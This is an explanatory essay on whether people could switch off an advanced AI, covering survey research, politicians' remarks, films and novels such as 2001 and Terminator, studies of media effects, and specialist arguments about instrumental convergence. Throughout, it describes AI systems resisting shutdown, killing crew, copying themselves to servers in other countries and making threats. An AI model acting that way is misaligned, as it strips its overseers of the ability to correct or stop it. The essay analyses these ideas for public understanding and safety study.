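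An experiment could answer the question better than any of these comparisons. Researchers could give a random half of their respondents an accurate account of an AI system avoiding shutdown, then ask everyone whether people could switch off a more advanced one. If those who read the account were more doubtful, it would probably be the cause.

### "Cannot just be shut off"

The best collection of reasons for trusting human control is in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed and why, and the paper analyses the written answers of the 31% who disagreed.

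The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and about a fifth thought AI was not yet a threat. Only 8.8% wrote that AI would stay under human control. That is about 30 people, based on the report's figure of 0.6% for two respondents.

The 8.8% figure doesn't measure how many Americans trust people to control AI. Respondents who thought climate change was more urgent may have been just as confident that people could stop an AI, but had no reason to say so. Some people who accepted the statement may also have thought AI was controllable, but Rethink Priorities did not code their answers.

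The confident respondents gave several reasons. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed." But engineers train modern models on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a model can behave in ways that nobody specified. Another was sure that companies could control exactly what AI does, because most of them had managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. That shows that companies have a lot of influence over their models, but a filter that usually works doesn't give them exact control.

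Other respondents thought AI had no motive to take over because it has no emotions. This argument addresses only the worry that AI would resist shutdown, and specialists' arguments about self-preservation don't assume that AI has emotions. A system might avoid shutdown because it couldn't finish its task once it was off.

Another person wrote, "AI will always rely on humans," which is harder to dismiss. Every copy of an AI needs a machine to run on, and so far people have built those machines and kept them powered. But the people it relies on may not be the people who want to stop it. A copy on a rented server depends on a hosting company that may not know what its customer is running.

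One respondent who admitted not fully understanding AI asked why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off." Rethink Priorities suspects that many of the answers about control rest on misunderstandings. That seems right for the answers about programming, but the question about the computer is a good one, and many systems can be shut off that way.

### Two presidents and the plug

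Barack Obama made the same point, partly as a joke, in a 2016 White House interview with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. *WIRED* published the interview online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Ito said that AI with general abilities would need a dozen or two more breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama replied that somebody should stay close to the power cord. "Right when you see it about to happen," he said, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man."

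Obama's joke depends on having someone in the right place and seeing the danger in advance. Ito had just given a reason to think people would see it coming. In the same conversation, Obama was more serious about hostile people breaking into systems, and he saw guarding against them as an extension of existing cybersecurity work.

Donald Trump was more confident ten years later. Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026) transcribes a 2 September interview with a British broadcaster. Turner asked whether there were guardrails in case thinking machines turned against humanity. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," Trump answered. He then compared the worry about AI to old predictions that television would put the movies out of business.

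Trump did not explain what the gear was. Later that month, on 13 September, PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted a need for some regulation, without giving details, and attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces." The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported that a day later he gave a different reason for confidence, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

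His second argument is better than his first, because a president with legal power over a company can order it to shut down its model even if it doesn't want to. But the order only works if the company can still stop the system, and American law would be much less useful against copies in other countries. The president also has to recognise the emergency, which is less likely if he has dismissed earlier warnings as a conspiracy.

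In Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026), the political commentator David Pakman objected to Trump's "little gear" remark. He said it would be funny if Trump had been talking about a robot vacuum cleaner, but that Trump was describing how humanity would keep control of AI that might be superhuman.

### When "just unplug it" is right

Pakman's vacuum cleaner is easy to switch off. It is in the living room, only its owner controls it, the owner can see when it sucks in the curtains, and the worst result of stopping it is a dirty carpet. A far more capable AI system can be switched off in the same way as long as four equivalent conditions hold.

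The first is that people know every place where the system is running. The respondent who asked about "the computer" imagined one machine, but a model may run on thousands. That doesn't matter if its operator has a complete list of them and the model has not copied itself anywhere else.

Second, one operator must control all those machines, or at least be able to have them all stopped together. A government with authority over several operators could also fill this role, and Trump's point about legal power is strongest in that case.

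The third condition is early detection. The operator has to notice the problem before the system has spread and before it has done damage that a shutdown can't reverse. If an agent has already sent stolen medical records to a thousand addresses, shutting it down does not undo the leak.

Finally, someone with the authority to stop the system must be willing to do so. Obama's person beside the power cord is no help if they need permission from a manager who is asleep. The harm a shutdown would cause matters here too, mainly because it makes people hesitate, although a sufficiently harmful shutdown would be a failure even if nobody hesitated.

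When all four conditions hold, even a very intelligent system has little chance of resisting shutdown. Doubters who say that AI will be too clever to switch off have a stronger case if they mean the period before anyone tries to do so.

Whether an AI system can be shut down depends largely on the people who run it. A company can keep a model on its own servers, limit its access to the internet, monitor what it does and name an employee who may stop it without asking anyone. It can't apply these controls to copies of an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded.

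## How do films and novels portray attempts to switch off an AI?

In the most famous stories about runaway computers, the first attempt to switch the machine off nearly always fails, usually because the machine fights back, but many of these machines lose in the end. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew, but the surviving astronaut takes it apart as it sings.

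The table sorts seven influential cases by the five ways a shutdown can fail.

| Story | What people try | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" (short story, 1954) | An engineer jumps for the switch | Resistance, timing | The machine wins |
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | Two governments cut a data link, then sabotage the missiles | Resistance, reach | The machine rules the world |
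| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Two astronauts plan to disconnect HAL | Resistance | One of them disconnects it |
| *Star Trek*, "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | The crew try to cut the power and take back the controls | Resistance, timing, cost | The captain talks the machine into shutting itself down |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Officers consider disconnecting the computer | Cost | The computer gives up the war |
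| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Operators try to shut Skynet down | Resistance | Nuclear war, which the heroes try to prevent by changing the past |
| The last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023, 2025) | Agents hunt for the AI's source code | Reach, will, resistance | The agents trap it on a small drive |

### Too slow for the machine

In Fredric Brown's "Answer," a story barely a page long, an engineer named Dwar Ev throws a switch that links the computers of 96 billion planets into one machine. A colleague asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps to turn it off, but lightning from a clear sky kills him and welds the switch in place.

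In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer", Dwar Ev has nearly everything he needs to shut down a computer that claims to be God. There is a single switch, he is standing near it, and he understands the danger within a second. Brown can make him fail only by giving the computer a power that no real computer has, striking him with lightning whose source is never explained. The story depends on this failure, because if Dwar Ev had reached the switch, the computer's claim would have been only a boast.

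Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, is too fast for its operators. But the first film doesn't mention anyone trying to turn it off. A soldier from the future says only that the network got smart, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond."

Perhaps the best-known failed shutdown in cinema is the one in *Terminator 2*, which happens off screen. A few lines of dialogue explain that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 in the morning. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Viewers never see the operators or learn what they tried.

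### Machines that resist and lose

In *2001*, the ship's computer, HAL, reports an antenna fault that the astronauts cannot find. Dave Bowman and Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them, and agree that they may have to disconnect it. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is working outside, turns off the hibernating crew's life support, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, enters the room that holds HAL's circuits and pulls out the modules one by one. HAL's mind fades as he works, and it sings "Daisy Bell" before going silent.

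In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman succeeds in disconnecting HAL, though anyone who remembers only its famous refusal to open the doors ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.") could easily think nobody could turn it off. HAL has no way to defend the room that contains its circuits, so once Bowman is inside, it can only plead with him. The agent in the Brown University scenario was in much the same position after its operators finally sent a technician to pull the cable.

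Arthur C. Clarke puts more of the blame on people in the novel he wrote alongside the film. HAL had orders both to report information accurately and to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole. If they were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer restarts it and later tells it that the crew must leave it behind to be destroyed. HAL accepts this and helps them escape. The main difference from the first novel, where HAL resisted being stopped, is that its designer has told it the truth.

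"The Ultimate Computer", which aired on American television a few weeks before *2001* opened, shows more failed attempts. Starfleet installs a computer called M-5 to run the starship *Enterprise* without its crew. M-5 soon begins drawing extra power for no clear reason and turning off life support in empty parts of the ship. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, insists that it is working properly. Then it destroys an unmanned freighter, and Captain Kirk orders his crew to take it offline.

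The crew can't switch M-5 off, because it has surrounded itself with a force field. When a crewman tries to disconnect its power supply, it links itself to the ship's engines, and the surge of energy kills him. The manual override fails too, because M-5 has rerouted the controls. It then attacks friendly ships in what should have been an exercise, killing 53 people on one and everyone aboard another.

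Kirk finally asks M-5 what its purpose is, and it answers that it exists to protect lives. When he points out that it has committed murder, it shuts itself down as punishment. The shutdown leaves the *Enterprise* crippled just as the other ships are preparing to destroy it, so even though Kirk succeeds, the crew is nearly killed. His method also depends entirely on the computer's conscience. Daystrom had copied patterns from his own mind into M-5, and a machine without them might have ignored the argument.

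Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) has a more literal off switch. The autopilot of a giant spaceship is following an old order never to return to Earth, and it fights the captain when he decides to go home. The suspense in the fight comes from whether he can reach the autopilot's switch. He struggles to his feet and turns it from automatic to manual, which stops the autopilot immediately.

### When people remove the switch themselves

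D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* is about a computer that its makers designed to be impossible to stop. The American government gives it permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons because it is unemotional and nobody can attack it. In the film version, the computer sits inside a mountain with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. These defences are meant to keep enemies out, but they also prevent its owners from shutting it down.

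Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and the two begin exchanging information faster than anyone can follow. This alarms both governments, and they cut the connection. Each computer fires a nuclear missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, but people die in both the novel and the film.

Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, and his colleagues next try deception, planning to disable the missiles during routine maintenance. In the film they also try to overload the computer with a modified test program. Colossus detects the overload and has the programmers shot. It has also been watching the missile work, and it sets off two of the warheads as a warning. At the end it tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He replies "Never!" in the film, but the novel ends with "Never?"

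In Jones's two sequels, people do manage to disable Colossus, but this leads to a new disaster that sets up the third book. Martians arrive wanting half of Earth's oxygen, and taking it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

The engineers in *WarGames* also want to remove human hesitation. Many missile officers refuse to turn their keys during a surprise drill, so the engineers give control of the missiles to WOPR, a computer that constantly runs war simulations. A teenage hacker who thinks he has found a games company starts a simulation called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't tell a simulation from a real war. It shows the military a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and when the officers decline to retaliate, it starts working out the launch codes itself.

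In *WarGames*, someone suggests disconnecting the computer WOPR, but the engineers refuse because the system will launch every missile if WOPR goes down. They are deterred by the consequences of a shutdown rather than by resistance from WOPR. The danger comes from how people wired the missiles and would be just as great if the computer were completely passive, whereas Colossus chooses to retaliate. The hacker and WOPR's creator solve the problem by making the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then applies the lesson to nuclear war and stops.

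In *Terminator 2*, too, the US military had taken human decisions out of strategic defence before Skynet became self-aware. The people in these three stories feared that someone would fail to fire the missiles in a crisis. They removed the humans who could have refused, but gave much less thought to how they would regain control of the missiles.

### No single machine to stop

Most of these computers are in one place, so the heroes know where to go. But in *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet is software running on ordinary computers around the world. The military uses Skynet to clear a virus from its networks, unaware that the virus is Skynet itself. The heroes fight their way into a mountain bunker to destroy Skynet's core, but find that it doesn't have one, and the missiles launch.

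This is probably the closest any *Terminator* film comes to the problem of open-weight models. Skynet spreads by itself, while people choose to download and run open-weight models, but John Connor would face the same difficulty in either case.

The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*, is an AI called the Entity that has spread through the world's networks. It first appears aboard a Russian submarine, where it fools the crew into firing at an enemy that doesn't exist. The torpedo turns back and sinks the submarine. The Entity's original source code is still in the wreck, and a two-part key unlocks it.

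Governments want the key so they can control the Entity and use it against one another. The secret agent Ethan Hunt wants it so he can destroy the Entity. The people with the most power to support a shutdown would rather own the system than stop it, a failure of will that is rare in fiction.

In the second film, the Entity seizes one country's nuclear arsenal after another. It plans to shelter in a protected data vault while a war destroys the world outside. Hunt's team combines the source code with a program one member wrote, lures the Entity onto a small drive, and pulls the drive out in a fraction of a second. This confines an AI that had been everywhere to a single device. The agent described earlier, with copies in four countries, would be far harder to trap.

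### What studies of AI fiction have found

Seven famous stories can't show how often fictional shutdowns fail, since some are famous because the shutdown went badly. Researchers have studied larger collections of stories, but none of the studies described here counted shutdown attempts.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), sorts what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

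- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope AI will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
- They hope AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope with its fear. *Colossus* fits the last pair almost exactly, because the president acquires what he thinks is a perfect defence system and discovers that it rules him. A failed shutdown fits naturally only with that pair, because someone whose work has become redundant, or whose friends prefer the company of machines, may be living with AI that anyone could turn off.

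*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, describes a computer analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles that identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. This is good evidence that the subject is common, but it doesn't show how the films end. The captain in *WALL-E*, who succeeds in switching off his ship's autopilot, talks about control as much as Forbin, who fails to shut down Colossus.

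The report's other conclusions come from four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including film scholars, AI researchers, journalists and politicians. The participants found that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend towards extremes of hope or fear and usually give AI a human body. The report says it is not a systematic review. Experts in a discussion are likely to think of the same well-known films as everyone else, so the workshops may have made the *Terminator* pattern look more typical than it is.

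The pattern is also partly Western. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japan. Another Japanese character, the giant robot Tetsujin-28, has no will of its own and obeys whoever holds its remote control, including criminals who steal it. The series gives readers reason to worry about who has the control rather than whether it works.

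### Why a working switch makes a poor story

The Royal Society notes that storytelling favours conflict and that a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. A shutdown that works immediately gives the audience no time to worry. If Bowman and Poole had disconnected HAL on the day of its first mistake in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they would have flown on to Jupiter with help from Earth, and the film would have lost its villain.

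This creates a selection effect, in which the cases people see differ systematically from those that exist. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a version of it the "Good-story bias." He argued that if films and novels shape what people find plausible, people should suspect themselves of overestimating any scenario that makes a good story.

The number of failed shutdowns in fiction is weak evidence of how often real ones would fail. Suppose writers are a thousand times as likely to tell the story of a failed shutdown as of a successful one. If 1 in 100 real shutdowns failed, about 91% of the stories would be about failures. If half failed, 99.9% would be. Audiences would see almost the same films in both cases, although a shutdown would be 50 times as likely to fail in the second.

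Dull failures make poor stories, just as easy shutdowns do, so the bias toward drama doesn't mean that real shutdowns must be easier than films suggest. Bostrom's example was sudden human extinction without warning, which he thought might be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors but wouldn't be much fun to watch. An AI that escapes because an employee misread an alert would also make a dull film. Correcting for the bias should make people less confident in dramatic failures and more alert to boring ones, and it is hard to say in advance how the two adjustments would balance.

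But audiences also like to see the heroes win. HAL, M-5, WOPR and the Entity all cause terrible trouble, and people stop all four. In these stories the official procedure fails, and then one brave or clever person succeeds at the last moment. Someone who took them literally would underestimate ordinary off switches and expect too much of a lone hero.

Money may reinforce both habits. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that "movies are green-lit based on past movies." The 1970 film of *Colossus*, in which the computer wins, cost $2 million and earned about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked. *WarGames* cost $12 million and earned about $125 million worldwide. *Colossus* had no major stars and opened with no publicity, so its ending may not have been the problem. Still, a studio comparing the two would have little reason to make another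 film in which the machine wins.

Older stories show that a successful shutdown can be dramatic if someone must make a sacrifice or trick the machine. Talos, a bronze giant in Greek myth who may be the first killer robot in literature, guarded Crete by throwing stones at ships. In one ancient version, Medea promises to make him immortal, then pulls out the nail that seals his only vein, and his lifeblood runs out.

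### What the stories leave out

Fiction can still help people think about shutdown. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the journal *SFRA Review*, argues that it lets the public examine whether a scenario is plausible, so that they can dismiss unfounded fears and consider strange ones. *WarGames* is useful in this way because its engineers ask what else will happen if they turn the computer off, which a hospital manager could ask about any computer system. Brown's lightning bolt doesn't help in this way because the story gives no explanation for it that readers could examine.

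Four of the seven machines in the table control nuclear weapons, which makes them much harder to shut down. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, point out that chatbots learn from text on the internet, where America's launch codes are very unlikely to appear. This is a fair objection to Skynet, but a weaker one to AI agents that can break into computers and look for unpublished information. An AI could also survive a shutdown without missiles if it had a copy of itself elsewhere.

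Copies of the AI are surprisingly rare in these plots. HAL has a twin on Earth, but no one worries that HAL might send itself there. Part of the reason may be practical. The Royal Society notes that film and television need bodies, and they probably need places too. Bowman floating among HAL's glowing modules makes a memorable scene, but it would be much harder to film technicians in different countries checking lists of rented servers, which a real shutdown might require.

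Commercial pressure hardly appears either. Governments or space agencies run most of the machines, so nobody has to choose between safety and sales. Skynet does come from a company, Cyberdyne Systems, but in *Terminator 2* the heroes show Miles Dyson, the engineer behind the project, what his work will lead to, and he agrees to destroy it. He dies doing so that same night. The film doesn't show how Cyberdyne's directors would have responded, or whether a competitor was close to building the same chip. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), someone else does build an equivalent of Skynet.

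Characters usually realise quickly and with certainty that the machine has gone wrong, because it does something terrible or announces what it has become. "The Ultimate Computer" is the main exception. M-5's first odd behaviour is only a change in power use, and its inventor has a reassuring explanation. A writer portraying a more ordinary failure could have spent the whole episode on the crew arguing about whether the readings meant anything while M-5 kept running the ship.

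## Do these stories change what people expect?

Films give people much of their vocabulary for talking about dangerous AI, but there is little evidence that watching them makes the average person more afraid of it. None of the main studies measured whether films make people doubt that an off switch would work, so that effect is unknown.

The claim that films shape opinion about AI can mean three things. People may use films to talk about AI, saying "like *The Matrix*" instead of giving a long description. People who watch a lot of science fiction may hold different beliefs about AI from people who watch little. Or the films may have caused those beliefs.

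Researchers can show that people draw on films by counting how often they mention them. To show a link between viewing and belief, researchers need a survey that measures both in the same people and adjusts for age, education and other differences between fans and everyone else. It is harder to show that films cause the beliefs, because people who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about them. The best method is to show a film to a random half of a group and then compare the two halves. A weaker method is to interview the same people twice and check whether those who had watched more by the first interview changed their minds more by the second.

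### Fiction as shorthand

The most detailed evidence of how people use these stories comes from interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, reported in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half about three years later. None of the students studied a technical subject. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected.

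Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Eight students thought science fiction had no influence on them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. About a third of the sample used a science fiction title as shorthand without explaining what they meant by it.

The students rarely treated the films as forecasts. Two called science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it exaggerated a real problem. The students typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. One thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* as soon as the interview began, but on reflection decided that nothing like them would happen.

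Surveys with shorter questions have found far fewer mentions of fiction. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 US adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction was mentioned by 11%, including 35 people who named the *Terminator* films or Skynet and 10 who named HAL or *2001*. In *Scary Robots*, a UK survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction.

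The results range from 2% to 83% largely because the questions were so different. A student trying to imagine the worst possible future will often think of a film, because that is where most people have seen such a future. Someone explaining AI to a friend has less reason to think of one. A person who mentions Skynet therefore probably knows the story, but the mention is weak evidence that the story is why they worry.

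### Do science fiction viewers worry more?

Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a film or series. But they were no more opposed to AI, and no more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box, the researchers' term for answers about technology getting out of control or doing great harm.

Six months later, in autumn 2020, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. They measured support for AI with questions about developing it, funding research and banning it. How much science fiction people had been watching did not predict whether their support rose or fell, but how often they followed technology news did. After allowing for other differences, support shifted about 0.3 points further in AI's favour, on a five-point scale, among people who followed such news almost daily than among those who seldom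 did.

Two opposite links with science fiction may explain why there is no overall one. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had an estimated score of 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the researchers' model, compared with 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues had an estimated score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did.

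Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made the menacing films look exaggerated. Frightening stories may also have made better conversation than friendly ones. Both explanations are plausible guesses. The combined effects were small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 US residents in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Of these, 228 thought AI could take over the world, and 624 thought it could replace human jobs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think a takeover was possible.

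People who found on-screen AI realistic were slightly more likely to believe in an AI takeover (24%) than those who found it unrealistic (19%). Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. The belief in a takeover may also have come first, since someone who already expects one has good reason to find *The Terminator* realistic. Those who found on-screen AI realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films mainly spread fear.

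*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 people with an average age of 66 and found that those who remembered more film robots were less anxious about real ones. According to Penn State, the researchers asked them to list up to three films with a robot, and found that sympathetic and human-like robots reduced anxiety. But everyone in the sample remembered at least one film, so the researchers could not compare them with people who remembered none. The link may also exist because people who are comfortable with technology remember more robots.

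Penn State also describes research in which older people welcomed robots as helpers but worried about losing control of the social order to them. The researchers thought the media might have contributed to that worry.

Cave and colleagues' UK survey is a rough test of a simpler idea, that people believe the stories they hear most often. The survey described eight possible futures, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. One was that AI might make computers "more powerful than us", which 44% of respondents had heard in the media or in conversation and 30% thought likely. Only 30% had heard that AI might strengthen the military with smarter weapons, but 42% thought that likely, so many people evidently believed a prediction they could not remember hearing.

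### Reminding people of killer robots

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, came closer to testing for a causal effect. In an article for Good Authority, they describe a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person making the decision to kill. Half the respondents reported which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, before answering the questions about weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them.

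Neither the film questions nor the label had a significant effect on respondents as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. Asking about films first probably caused that extra opposition, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. The experiment can't show whether watching the films had made these people more opposed in the first place, because the researchers didn't control how many they had seen.

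The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If a reminder raised opposition from 50% to 55%, a survey with 500 people in each half would miss the difference about two times in three.

Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined pictures with arguments about AI. Support was lowest among people who saw AI presented as a danger alongside menacing images, such as Skynet, and highest among those who saw it presented as progress alongside friendly robots. One interpretation is that film images strengthen existing arguments. A news report about AI agents illustrated with a metal skull may therefore have more influence than either the film or the report alone.

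*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, also supports a cautious view. It describes science fiction as a cultural frame of reference whose effect on non-experts depends heavily on context.

### What the studies imply about shutdown

The table gives the question in each study that came closest to asking whether people could switch off an advanced AI.

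| Study | Closest question (paraphrased) | Why it doesn't measure doubt about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | Will AI make computers more powerful than us? | A more powerful computer might still have a working off switch |
| Nader and colleagues | Can AI take over the world? | It leaves out whether people could stop the attempt |
| Brewer and colleagues | Do you support developing, funding or banning AI? | A supporter of AI may doubt the switch, and an opponent may trust it |
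| Carpenter and Young, in Good Authority | Do you oppose autonomous weapons? | People may object to a weapon that always stops on command |
| Sundar and colleagues | How anxious do robots make you? | A person can dislike robots and still expect to be able to unplug them |

If films affect doubts about shutdown at all, they probably change the kind of failure people imagine more than the number of people who expect one. The best-known film computers fight back when people try to shut them down, so viewers can picture that more easily than a copy of an AI running undiscovered on a rented server.

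Vicsek and Pinter's interviews give this idea some indirect support. The students described bad futures vividly and good ones only vaguely, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of stories about good ones. Shutdowns that work without drama are also rare on screen, so people may find them harder to imagine than failures. But the students could describe a robot uprising in detail without expecting one.

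Researchers could test whether these stories change expectations by randomly assigning people to watch Bowman disconnecting HAL, a scene about Skynet's failed shutdown, or something unrelated. Everyone would then judge whether people could switch off a model on one company's servers, and whether they could switch off one with copies in four countries. Each group would need about 1,600 people for a good chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

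### Dismissing the danger as a film plot

Fiction can also make people less worried. In the Rethink Priorities study of Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk, 2.9%, or only about ten people, dismissed the danger because it resembled science fiction. Others may have had the same thought without writing it down.

A few of the Budapest students also reacted against the films. They thought the portrayals were so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The students who thought the danger was centuries away reacted more mildly, since they could accept that the films had a point without feeling any need to act on it. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction.

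Resemblance to a film is a weak reason to dismiss a danger, since films also depict epidemics and floods, which do happen. The resemblance gives some reason to doubt a prediction that depends on details that exist mainly for drama, such as armies of robot soldiers, but much less reason to doubt one about the duller failures that films tend to leave out, such as a misread alert.

These opposite reactions could also cancel out in a survey. Suppose a film makes ten in every hundred viewers more doubtful about an off switch and ten less doubtful by the same amount. The average would stay the same, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the film had no effect, even though a fifth of the audience had changed their minds. So the studies that found no overall effect don't rule out strong effects on particular people.

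### What else could explain the doubt?

General concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys in 2023, when HAL and Skynet had already been famous for decades. Something new must have set off that rise, even if old films influenced how people understood it.

One possible cause is the arrival of ChatGPT. Another is that some of the people building AI began warning the public about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Such a warning can be more persuasive than a film because companies know their own products and usually have reason to play down the dangers, but some listeners may suspect them of exaggerating their products' power. The chatbots and the warnings arrived too close together for anyone to separate their effects using Pew's figures.

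The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films, and more on what they had seen AI do, than the students interviewed earlier. They also talked more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought AI's rapid progress meant the films might be right, while others thought using AI showed that the films were exaggerated. Because the two groups were made up of different students, some of the change may come from who took part.

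The evidence that stories change attitudes is stronger for news coverage than for films. Brewer and colleagues found that following technology news predicted a change in people's attitudes, which in 2020 was towards support for AI. Of 114 stories they examined from major American news outlets, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026) also reports that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences expectations about AI.

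The Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls from September 2026 showed little or no rise in pessimism about AI, even though reports of AI agents getting out of control could have increased doubt that year. A few weeks of alarming news may matter less than years of coverage, or the effect may have come too late to appear in these polls.

Distrust of companies and governments best matches the reasons people give. In the UK survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One person explained that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks." Another thought governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence." They wrote this several years before ChatGPT, so neither chatbots nor the recent warnings can have caused their distrust. Films are also an unlikely source, since they seldom deal with commercial pressure. Carpenter and Young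 likewise found that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears about autonomous weapons, and that most gave moral or practical objections.

The seven students who denied any influence from science fiction later mentioned it, which suggests that people don't always know where their beliefs come from. People may also feel more respectable blaming the government than admitting that HAL frightened them as children. But anyone who has watched a company delay an expensive product recall has a real example of people failing to stop something they could have stopped.

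## What do specialists say about whether shutdown can be assured?

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing asked what would become of people if machines came to think better than they do. He said that even if humans could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. Turing was explaining why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, and he didn't examine whether cutting the power would work.

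Specialists now mostly accept that a company can stop a system that runs only on machines the company controls. Nobody has shown how to guarantee a shutdown once a system can interfere with it or has spread to other machines. Specialists disagree about how likely such a system is and how much the lack of a guarantee matters.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

The usual argument for expecting an AI to resist shutdown is that it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a robot could avoid being switched off for this reason even if it were indifferent to its own survival. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that very different goals give a capable agent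 the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than the coffee line suggests:

1. The system acts as if it has a goal, and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most goals, it will do better if it stays on.
3. It knows that people might switch it off, and it has some way of preventing them.
4. Nothing else it cares about weighs heavily enough against preventing them.
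5. It will therefore probably try.

Many existing systems lack the knowledge or means to resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so its goals don't affect whether it can be shut down. Thornley worries that AI companies are now building agents that understand the wider world, and are giving them web browsers, robot limbs and ways to message people. An agent with those tools could resist shutdown by copying itself to a new server or making threats.

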